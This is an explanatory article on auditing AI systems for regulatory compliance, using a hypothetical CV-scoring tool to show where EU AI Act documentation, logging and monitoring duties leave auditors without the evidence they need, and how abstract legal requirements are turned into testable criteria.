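# Auditing AI systems for regulatory compliance: methods, gaps and missing documentation

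## What is a compliance audit of an AI system?

A compliance audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system, and the process behind it, meets stated rules. The rules can come from a law such as the EU's AI Act, a technical standard, a contract or a company's policy. Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accountants, aircraft certifiers and medical-device inspectors, who have carried out audits for decades. AI auditing is much newer, and people often use the word "audit" to mean quite different things.

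*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in general terms as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far an organisation meets a set of criteria.

### From a rule to a judgement

A compliance audit begins with a rule. Someone turns the rule into an audit criterion, a statement specific enough for evidence to confirm or contradict. The auditor then collects evidence and judges whether it satisfies the criterion.

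In ISO's scheme, a legal rule can itself be the audit criterion. That works for a rule like "keep an extinguisher on every floor", but it works badly for AI. For example, an auditor can't directly test a rule that software for ranking job applicants must not discriminate against women. One possible criterion is the four-fifths rule from American employment regulation, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites this as a case where regulators have specified fairness. For evidence, the auditor takes last year's scores. If 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women got through to an interview, the rates are 30% and 20%. The ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the auditor records non-compliance with that criterion.

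Calculating the results of an audit is easier than agreeing on which criterion to use, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false positive rates differed by race, so that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that both sides drew on the same data. More evidence would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had never agreed on which criterion the tool should meet.

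ISO counts records, statements of fact and other information as audit evidence if they are relevant to the criteria and the auditor can verify them. Auditors generally work from samples because they have limited time and money, so an audit's conclusion can be no more reliable than its sampling. By ISO's standard, a good audit procedure should lead two auditors working separately to similar conclusions in similar circumstances. This is difficult at present for the most capable general-purpose models, for which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found no set of criteria that was universally accepted or detailed enough.

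### What an audit is not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, and a capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Neither requires a rule to judge the result against. A model that scores 91% on a reading test can't be called compliant or non-compliant until someone states what score the rule requires and for which use. Auditors can still use test results as evidence, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes technical testing as the usual way for them to gather evidence of legal compliance. But benchmarks are mostly run before release, under conditions the developer knows in advance, and companies can engineer products to pass tests. Vadlamani and colleagues give the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example.

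The distinction between audits and evaluations is unclear in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions for an audit from aerospace, where certifiers have long audited how the parts of an aircraft work together. The auditor is external and independent, the procedure follows a standard, and the tests happen at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft is tested on the whole aircraft. The paper then reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems beyond the model alone. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify who the auditor was. The paper concludes that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". Nearly two-thirds of the documents only proposed or conceptualised a method, and the search leaned towards academic databases,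 so the finding reflects research more than commercial auditing.

An audit can examine an AI system or the organisation that provides it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes both kinds of audit for recruitment software. The system audit covers the trained model, its training data, the servers and the cameras that record job interviews. The organisational audit checks whether the organisation has sensible rules and whether staff follow them. For example, it checks whether a person takes over when the software cannot reach a decision, whether more than one person checks the labels in the training data, and whether the company releases only versions that exceed its accuracy threshold. Auditors do this mostly by interviewing people and inspecting documents.

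A company can have excellent procedures and still use a discriminatory tool, and a tool can be fair even if nobody ever checked it. Ema and colleagues note that when the system itself is too hard to audit, the result gives assurance only about the organisation's controls. Job applicants who hear that a tool has "passed an audit" will probably assume that the tool itself was found to be fair.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, combined both objects in an early framework for internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out before launch. It has five stages:

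- In *scoping*, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
- In *mapping*, they find out who built which part, and start a list of ways the product could fail.
- In *artifact collection*, they gather the documents, including model cards (short accounts of a model's intended use and performance) and datasheets (the equivalent for a dataset).
- In *testing*, they try to provoke the failures on their list.
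- In *reflection*, they compare the results with the original expectations and agree on repairs with the engineers, or recommend dropping the product.

Auditors using this framework check a system against the company's own ethical principles, not the law. Its worked examples, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a screening tool for child abuse, are hypothetical, so the paper describes how such an audit could run but gives no evidence that one catches violations. Raji and colleagues also ask how close to equal a classifier's performance across groups must be. They thought thresholds similar to those in safety engineering could be developed, but offered none.

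### Who does what

Article 3 of the AI Act defines about seventy terms, but "auditor" is not one of them. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. A notified body is an officially designated outside assessor that checks certain systems against the Act's requirements.

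In practice, three kinds of people audit AI systems. The first, internal auditors, work for the company under audit. They usually have access to the code, the data and the people who made the decisions, but they share an interest with their employer. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

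When a company pays an outside auditor, the contract that gives the auditor access also limits it. Davis and colleagues report that when Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021, they covered only one product because they could not get the access they needed to cover more. Rules on independence address only part of this problem. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the city's definition of an independent auditor covers impartiality but not the strength of the evidence, such as whether somebody could have altered the logs.

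Journalists, academics and campaigners make up the remaining group. They need no permission and take no fee, but they generally see only a system's inputs and outputs. They also tend to audit a system after launch, when it may already have done harm. A customer who audits a supplier does not fit neatly into any of these groups. ISO calls that a second-party audit, as opposed to a first-party (internal) or third-party (independent) one.

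### A tool that scores job applicants

As an example, a small software firm, the tool company, sells a service that scores job applicants. It rents a language model (a program that learns to read and write by processing large amounts of text) over the internet from a larger firm, the model company, rather than training its own. The tool company's customer is an employer that hires warehouse and office workers.

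An applicant uploads a CV. The tool company's software extracts the text, adds the job description and a page of scoring instructions, and sends it all to the model. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 with two sentences of explanation. The employer's recruiters see a ranked list and normally interview only applicants above a cut-off the employer chose. Under the AI Act, the tool company is the provider of a high-risk system, the employer is the deployer, and the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model.

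The language model is only one part of the system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents, found the boundary between the two terms unclear, and proposed a clearer one. A model consists of an architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers set during training. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, the scoring instructions, the text extractor and the ranked list all lie outside the model. Two tools built on the same model could still treat women quite differently if one tool's instructions tell the model to mark down career gaps. An auditor who tests only the model would miss this, and so would most existing measures. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model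 and only 3% targeted the full system.

The boundary also affects who is held responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

An auditor of the hiring tool would ask for roughly the following.

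| What the auditor asks for | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Model version, dates of updates, description of training data, the developer's own test results | Model company |
| Scoring instructions and surrounding code, with every past version | Tool company |
| Test data and results, broken down by group | Tool company |
| Stated intended purpose and instructions for use | Tool company, with a copy at the employer |
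| Log of each application, its score and the versions that produced it | Tool company, if it kept one |
| Job descriptions, cut-off scores, training given to recruiters | Employer |
| Decisions to interview, hire or overrule the score | Employer |
| Applicants' sex, ethnicity, age and disability | Employer in part; often only the applicants |
| Later job performance | Employer for the people it hired; nobody for those it rejected |

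No single party has the whole list. The employer can write audit rights into its contract with the tool company, but it has no contract with the model company. Ema and colleagues expected this problem in supply chains, where contractual obligations get in the way and it may be unclear who pays for auditing the subcontractors. Davis and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the documents they reviewed discussed involving outside vendors. They rarely found the maker of a model and the firm building on it working together to trace the whole chain.

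### Where the audit breaks

This auditor lacks complete records, knowledge of the system's normal operating conditions, and a reliable sign of misbehaviour, and each gap causes a different step of the audit to fail.

An auditor cannot complete the evidence step if records are incomplete. Suppose the employer rejected a woman in March and she complains in October. The tool company still has her score, but it did not save that day's scoring instructions, and the model company has since replaced the model. Nobody can reconstruct how she got the score. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) states that an accurate check needs information on every aspect of the system that bears on compliance, and that some of it may have to come from parties the auditor has no reason to trust. Gaps are common even inside one firm. Raji and colleagues warned that documents may be scattered across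 teams or missing altogether, in which case internal auditors can sometimes order the engineers to write them afterwards. The employer's auditor cannot order the model company to do this.

Unknown operating conditions cause a problem earlier, by making the audit criterion vague. "The tool ranks applicants accurately in normal use", for example, can't be tested until someone defines normal use. *Article 3* defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. If the tool company described that purpose only as "for screening applicants", the criterion is just as vague. The company may have tested the tool on typed English CVs from office workers, while the employer uses it on phone photographs of CVs from warehouse applicants writing in a second language. It is then unclear whether a failure on those photographs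 counts against the tool. Vadlamani and colleagues encounter the same problem with any audit limited to use "within reason", since somebody has to decide what is reasonable.

The model and the applicants can also change over time. If the share of applicants above the cut-off falls from 30% to 18% in a month, the model company may have changed its model, or the employer may have advertised somewhere new. Without a baseline, which is a recorded measurement of normal operation, the auditor can't even tell whether 18% is unusual.

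Even with perfect records and a full description of normal use, an auditor can still misjudge a system, because a wrong score looks just like a right one. To know whether an applicant deserved her score of 41, the auditor would need the ground truth, which is how well she would have done the job. Employers can compare scores with results for the people they hired, but, as Ema and colleagues observe, they can't check whether a rejected candidate was unsuitable. The auditor therefore has no outcome to inspect for unfair rejections, the errors that matter most in discrimination law.

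Group statistics such as the four-fifths ratio partly avoid this problem, because they can expose a pattern without settling any single case. But they work only for the groups and failures that someone thought to test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) attributes this limit to audits with preset criteria in general. For example, if the hiring tool marked down every CV that mentioned a trade union, it could still pass every test for sex and race.

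## Which records do the rules require?

The EU's AI Act will soon require several of the records that the hiring tool's auditor lacks. It assigns most of the paperwork to the tool company, as provider, and a smaller share to the employer, as deployer. The model company has separate duties. In the United States, California and New York have passed narrower laws that cover developers of the most powerful models.

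### When the duties start

The Act originally required the hiring tool to comply by 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies were waiting for came late, as did some of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new calendar. The AI Office, which appears in that calendar, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

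| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system's market date is the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. The tool company could therefore launch in November 2027 and not need a technical file for as long as it left the design alone. Replacing the language model behind the scores looks like a significant change, but the European Union's explanatory recitals give no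 examples. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The drafting also leaves it unclear whether all the high-risk duties are postponed. The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the documentation and logging duties. The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports are elsewhere, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. But Section 1 also contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, and until that test takes effect, those articles have no systems to apply to. Cooley and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) both treat the high-risk duties as postponed together, which seems the sensible reading.

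### The technical file

An auditor would probably ask for the technical documentation first. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the provider to write this file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The file must contain enough information for an authority to assess compliance. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine items, which for the hiring tool would be roughly as follows.

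| Item | What the tool company would write |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | The tool's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, its connection to the rented model, the recruiters' screen, the instructions for use |
| 2. Design and development | How the company wrote the scoring instructions and integrated the model, what the score should optimise, where the data came from, signed and dated test reports, security measures |
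| 3. Functioning and limits | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harms such as discrimination, the CV formats and languages the tool accepts |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why these measures of performance suit a hiring tool |
| 5. Risk management | How the company finds and reduces risks |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the tool's life |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards the company followed, or a detailed description of what it did instead |
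| 8. Declaration | The company's formal statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements |
| 9. Monitoring | The plan for checking performance after launch |

A good file would settle some of the disputes that arise in an audit. If item 3 states that the tool accepts only typed CVs in English, the auditor can record that the employer went beyond the stated conditions by using it on phone photographs from warehouse applicants. Item 4 requires the provider to justify its choice of metric in writing, so a dispute like the one over COMPAS could at least start from a stated criterion. The Act does not set a passing score, though. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the provider to declare the level in the instructions for use.

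The file is weakest on the language model, which the tool company didn't make. Item 2 calls for datasheets on training data "where relevant", but the company has never seen the model's training data. To address this, Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A small firm that rents a model from a very large one may still have little say in what counts as necessary. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

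An employer can also become a provider by accident. If it uses a general chatbot instead of the hiring tool to rank CVs, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 makes the employer responsible for the whole technical file. The chatbot's developer must normally help by handing over documentation, describing known failure modes and giving access for testing, but it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have to document a system it knows very little about.

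The tool company in the example is small, so it may provide the nine items on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. According to Orrick, these firms must have fewer than 750 employees and meet limits on turnover or assets. Outside assessors must accept the form. How much information an auditor loses will depend on how much the Commission simplifies the form.

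### Logs

The technical file describes the tool in general, so the auditor needs logs to learn what happened to one applicant. Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that pick faces out of a crowd. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so the tool company might log "applicant 8841, score 41, 14 March" and consider the duty met. An auditor could object that this entry doesn't identify the model or the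 scoring instructions behind the score, so it can't help anyone notice a substantial modification. The auditor's reading seems better, but the article's wording doesn't settle the question.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The woman the employer rejected in March complained seven months later, when both companies could already have deleted the record of her score. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's intended purpose, so a lawyer could argue that companies should keep a hiring tool's logs for as long as an applicant has to sue. But data protection law limits how long companies may hold personal data.

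Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file available to the authorities for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. An auditor in the third year could therefore read how the tool is supposed to work but find no record of what it did in its first year.

### What the employer must do and keep

Article 26 gives the employer several duties, but the only records it expressly requires a private employer to keep are the logs. The employer must follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the tool performs and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. An employer that accepts phone photographs might struggle to show this. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk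 even when used properly, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authority.

Some deployers must also write an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit and insurance. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to describe the process in which it uses the tool, how long and how often it uses it, which groups the tool affects, what could go wrong and how people can complain. The council would also have to send the results to the market surveillance authority. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring a description of normal operating conditions from the organisation that runs the system. The warehouse employer doesn't have to write an assessment because it is an ordinary private company.

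### Monitoring and incident reports

After launch, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the tool company to gather, document and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, so that the company can judge whether the tool still complies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers should learn from experience and correct faults in time. The company's plan for this monitoring is part of the technical file. The original Act required the Commission to impose a common template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring tools.

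The tool company may find the data hard to get. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 obliges the employer to inform the tool company only "where relevant". The company knows which scores its tool gave, but it doesn't learn whom the employer interviewed or how the new staff performed unless the employer volunteers the information.

Serious incidents require a report to the authorities. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would come under fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* tells the provider to report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The outer limits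 run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system as part of an investigation if doing so could affect a later search for the cause. This rule preserves evidence that an auditor would want, but it binds only the provider, so the model company could replace the language model during those 15 days without breaking the rule.

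Unlike a power cut, a selection ratio of 0.67 goes unnoticed until somebody calculates it, and the tool company may not know the applicants' sex or ethnicity. A provider that never checks may never become "aware" of an incident, although it would then be neglecting its monitoring duty. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft for comment nearly eight weeks after that date.

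### Who checks the tool before it goes on sale

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two main routes for conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. Under the other, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

The hiring tool goes through internal control, as do the other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including those for education, credit, policing, migration and the courts, but not biometrics. No outsider has to assess the hiring tool before employers use it to rank people. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, and in doing so it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

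Providers of biometric systems can choose how their systems are assessed only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. If that law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

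Much therefore depends on standards, which have been slow to arrive. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the engineering site Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026. It is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI and covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reports, and to name who is responsible for each.

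EN 18286 is therefore a standard for the organisation. When the first citation appeared, no harmonised standard yet covered the requirements for the system itself, which include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In the meantime, the tool company has to describe its own solutions in item 7 of its technical file, and each auditor has to decide whether they are good enough. Biometric providers can't choose internal control until there are standards or common specifications to apply.

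The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the model company updates the rented model and the scores shift, the tool company may need to reassess its tool, but it can only do that if it knows about the update.

### What the authorities can demand to see

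A private auditor generally depends on a contract for access, while a national market surveillance authority has legal powers to obtain it. If the authority makes a reasoned request, the tool company must provide all the information and documents needed to demonstrate conformity, along with the logs under the company's control. Article 74, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also gives the authority full access to the training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection where appropriate.

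Source code is harder for an authority to obtain than documentation. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows access only under two conditions. The authority must need the code to assess conformity, and it must already have exhausted the tests and checks it can run on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For the hiring tool, the scoring instructions may matter more than the code around them. The Act doesn't state whether instructions to a language model count as source code or as documentation.

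If the model company holds the missing information, *Article 75* lets the national authority ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The employer's own auditor has no equivalent way to obtain the information.

The AI Office supervises a system directly when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. For example, if a company built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that tool. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office can then order access to the system, inspect premises, copy data, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to retain data and documents, which could save logs that would otherwise be deleted after six months. A company that refuses to comply risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its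 average daily income or turnover.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce discrimination law request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the employer if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they already have under other laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* includes the rejected applicant's rights to complain to the authority and to ask for an explanation of the decision, but neither right gives her the technical file.

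### Records for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the model company to write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists what the technical documentation must contain, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform. The required contents vary with the model's size and risk. As a firm that builds on the model, the tool company receives less detailed documentation than the authorities do.

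Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents does not cover this reporting duty.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives these duties more detail. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for model documentation, and signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, requires signatories to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Signing is useful evidence of compliance because developers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. But the European Union's recitals state that codes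 of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, so a signature carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard.

Nobody could enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Office can evaluate a model when the company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company complies, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk.

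### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

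New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to California's law, though New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The two state laws make more information public than the EU's AI Act does, because the Act's technical documentation goes to authorities rather than the public. But the state laws are of little use for auditing the hiring tool. An auditor could learn from SB 53 reports how the model company assesses the risk of a biological attack, but not how its model scores a CV with a career gap.

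### What nobody has to record

An auditor would still lack important records even if all three companies met every duty. No provision expressly requires the tool company to save each past version of its scoring instructions or to record the exact model version behind each score. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, but that description may be too general to reproduce a score from last March. The employer does not have to record its cut-off or when a recruiter overruled the ranking, so there may be no record of whether human oversight took place.

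The rules also don't require anyone to measure normal operation in a form that an auditor could use as a baseline. The technical file gives expected accuracy, based on tests before launch. Article 72 requires "relevant data" on performance after launch, and the provider decides in its monitoring plan what is relevant. It might track how often the service crashes but not the share of applicants above the cut-off. No rule requires the employer to find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere, and such a rule would be hard to write.

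EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, disability and trade union membership. The European Union's new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require deployers such as the employer to look for bias. A company that relies on the article may not pass the data to other parties or give them access to it, which appears to exclude a private auditor. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so nobody could later repeat the test on the same applicants.

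## How is a legal requirement turned into something an auditor can test?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Before an auditor can test this, somebody has to decide what the tool should be accurate about (the criterion), how to measure that (the measure), and which result is good enough (the threshold). The tool company makes most of these choices, and the auditor has to judge whether they are reasonable.

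### From "appropriate" to a number

The word "accurate" could lead to quite different tests of the hiring tool.

| Criterion | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads CVs correctly | Share of job titles, dates and qualifications extracted without error | Ignores the score itself |
| The score matches the judgement of experienced recruiters | Share of pairs of applicants that the tool and a recruiter put in the same order | Recruiters may be biased too |
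| The score predicts job performance | Correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings a year later | No ratings exist for rejected applicants |

Suppose the tool company chooses agreement with recruiters as its measure, and the tool and a recruiter put 74% of pairs in the same order. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The 74% looks respectable if two recruiters agree with each other on 78% of pairs, but poor if they agree on 95%. The Act doesn't prescribe a comparison of this kind, so the company could declare 74% in its instructions for use without one.

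The auditor also has to decide whether to measure accuracy across all CVs or separately for each format. If the tool extracted 95% of the details correctly from typed CVs but only 60% from phone photographs, and one CV in ten were a photograph, its overall accuracy would be 91.5%. It would pass a threshold of 90%, even though it would work badly for many of the warehouse applicants. It would fail if the criterion required 90% for each format.

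Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARLA* that an engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work. They see no consensus on which thresholds for bias, robustness and accuracy count as compliance in a given context. They expect much of conformity assessment to rest on expert judgement, and suggest that assessors record how they settled each threshold so that future standards can build on those decisions.

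Software engineers had similar trouble with earlier laws. *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems* (Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 280 relevant studies published from 2017 to 2023, of which 255 reported at least one challenge in complying with regulation. The most common of 14 categories of challenge was the abstractness of the rules, reported in 96 of the 255 studies (38%), ahead of conflicts with existing engineering practice (84) and the need for specialist knowledge (72). Difficulty in proving compliance appeared in 55.

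These figures show how often researchers mention a problem, not how often companies have it. Kosenkov and colleagues note that most of the studies mentioned challenges only to motivate their own work or as a side result, and few investigated them in depth. Ruohonen (2025), in *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*, similarly finds that researchers often call legal requirements vague and complex with little empirical evidence. The mapping study also covers software regulation in general, mostly on privacy and quality, and its coverage ends before the AI Act became law.

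More recent evidence on the Act itself is limited. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners. They found that organisations often had no structured way to record their obligations under the Act, pass changes in the law on to project teams, or trace each requirement to evidence. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own network, so the findings are a reasonable description of the problem but a poor estimate of how widespread it is.

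Lawmakers sometimes use abstract wording deliberately. They wanted Article 15 to cover both medical devices and hiring tools, and no single accuracy figure would suit both. Many of the studies that Kosenkov and colleagues reviewed accept abstract wording for this reason, while many others recommend rules that engineers can apply directly. With abstract wording, two companies can interpret the same sentence differently, and a company may not learn that its interpretation is wrong until an authority tells it.

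### Three ways to check

Once there is a criterion, auditors mainly use three methods to collect evidence, and each can prove something different.

| Method | What the auditor examines | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review by checklist | Technical file, test reports, written answers | The provider documented its choices, and the documents are complete and consistent | Whether the documents are true |
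| Process audit | Staff, change records, approvals | The company followed its procedures in the cases sampled | Whether those procedures produce a fair tool |
| Technical test | Scores for past applicants or for CVs written for the test | One version of the tool behaved in a certain way on those inputs | Other inputs, later versions, and what recruiters do with the scores |

In November 2026, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues published a detailed checklist for a tool very like the one in the example, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They wrote it with development and compliance staff at a bank, for companies that build recruitment software on someone else's language model. The checklist splits Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 items, and each item into one to 22 guiding questions, 488 in total. A provider is supposed to show with evidence that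 it satisfies every item.

Article 10, for example, requires data governance to be "appropriate" for the system's purpose. One checklist item under it has ten questions about design choices for the test data. They include which CV formats and languages the tool supports, how the company checked any translations of CVs, and whether the test data represent the real context of use. These are good questions for the hiring tool, since a truthful answer to the last would reveal that the company never tested CVs like those of the warehouse applicants.

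Punzi and colleagues also suggest evidence for some questions. To show which features of a CV the tool treats as signs of a good employee, the company could provide its prompt templates and the results of ablation tests, in which it removes one detail from a CV and records how the score changes. If the company uses an open model, it can also analyse the model's internals to show which features influenced the score. With a closed model, it has to rely more on its supplier's documents.

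The questions make the word "appropriate" much more concrete, but they don't define a passing answer. For example, almost any coherent paragraph would answer the question about how the company chose its evaluation metrics, and two auditors could disagree about whether the same paragraph satisfies the item. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users, so nobody knows how often auditors would disagree.

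A checklist also depends on the documents behind it. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searched the documentation of an open-source CV-ranking tool for 44 facts relevant to the system's risk level under the Act, such as its field of use and how autonomously it acts. The program could not establish 38 of them, though this somewhat overstates the gap because some of the 44 concern banned practices, which a developer has little reason to mention. The program then drafted requirements for the tool, and five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of them highly. But some of the experts noted that subjective wording left it unclear how much the developer had to do and how anyone would verify it. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for this tool named code files, which none of the experts opened.

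In a process audit, the auditor checks what people did. Suppose the tool company's procedure requires a second person to approve every change to the scoring instructions, and the company made 90 changes last year. The auditor picks 20 at random and finds an approval for each. That is decent evidence, but if 11 of the 90 changes lacked an approval, a random sample of 20 would miss all 11 about 5% of the time. Even 90 genuine approvals would prove only that somebody approved each change. Some of the studies in Kosenkov and colleagues' review describe companies that comply in a purely formal, "tick box" way, and such a company can easily do well in a process audit.

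For a technical test, the auditor could take 300 real CVs, copy each one, changing only the applicant's first name, and compare the scores. If the versions with women's names consistently score lower, the auditor has direct evidence that the name affects the score, regardless of what is written in the technical file. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the test covers only those CVs and names and that version of the model. The tool might still penalise women through details the auditor left unchanged, such as a year of parental leave.

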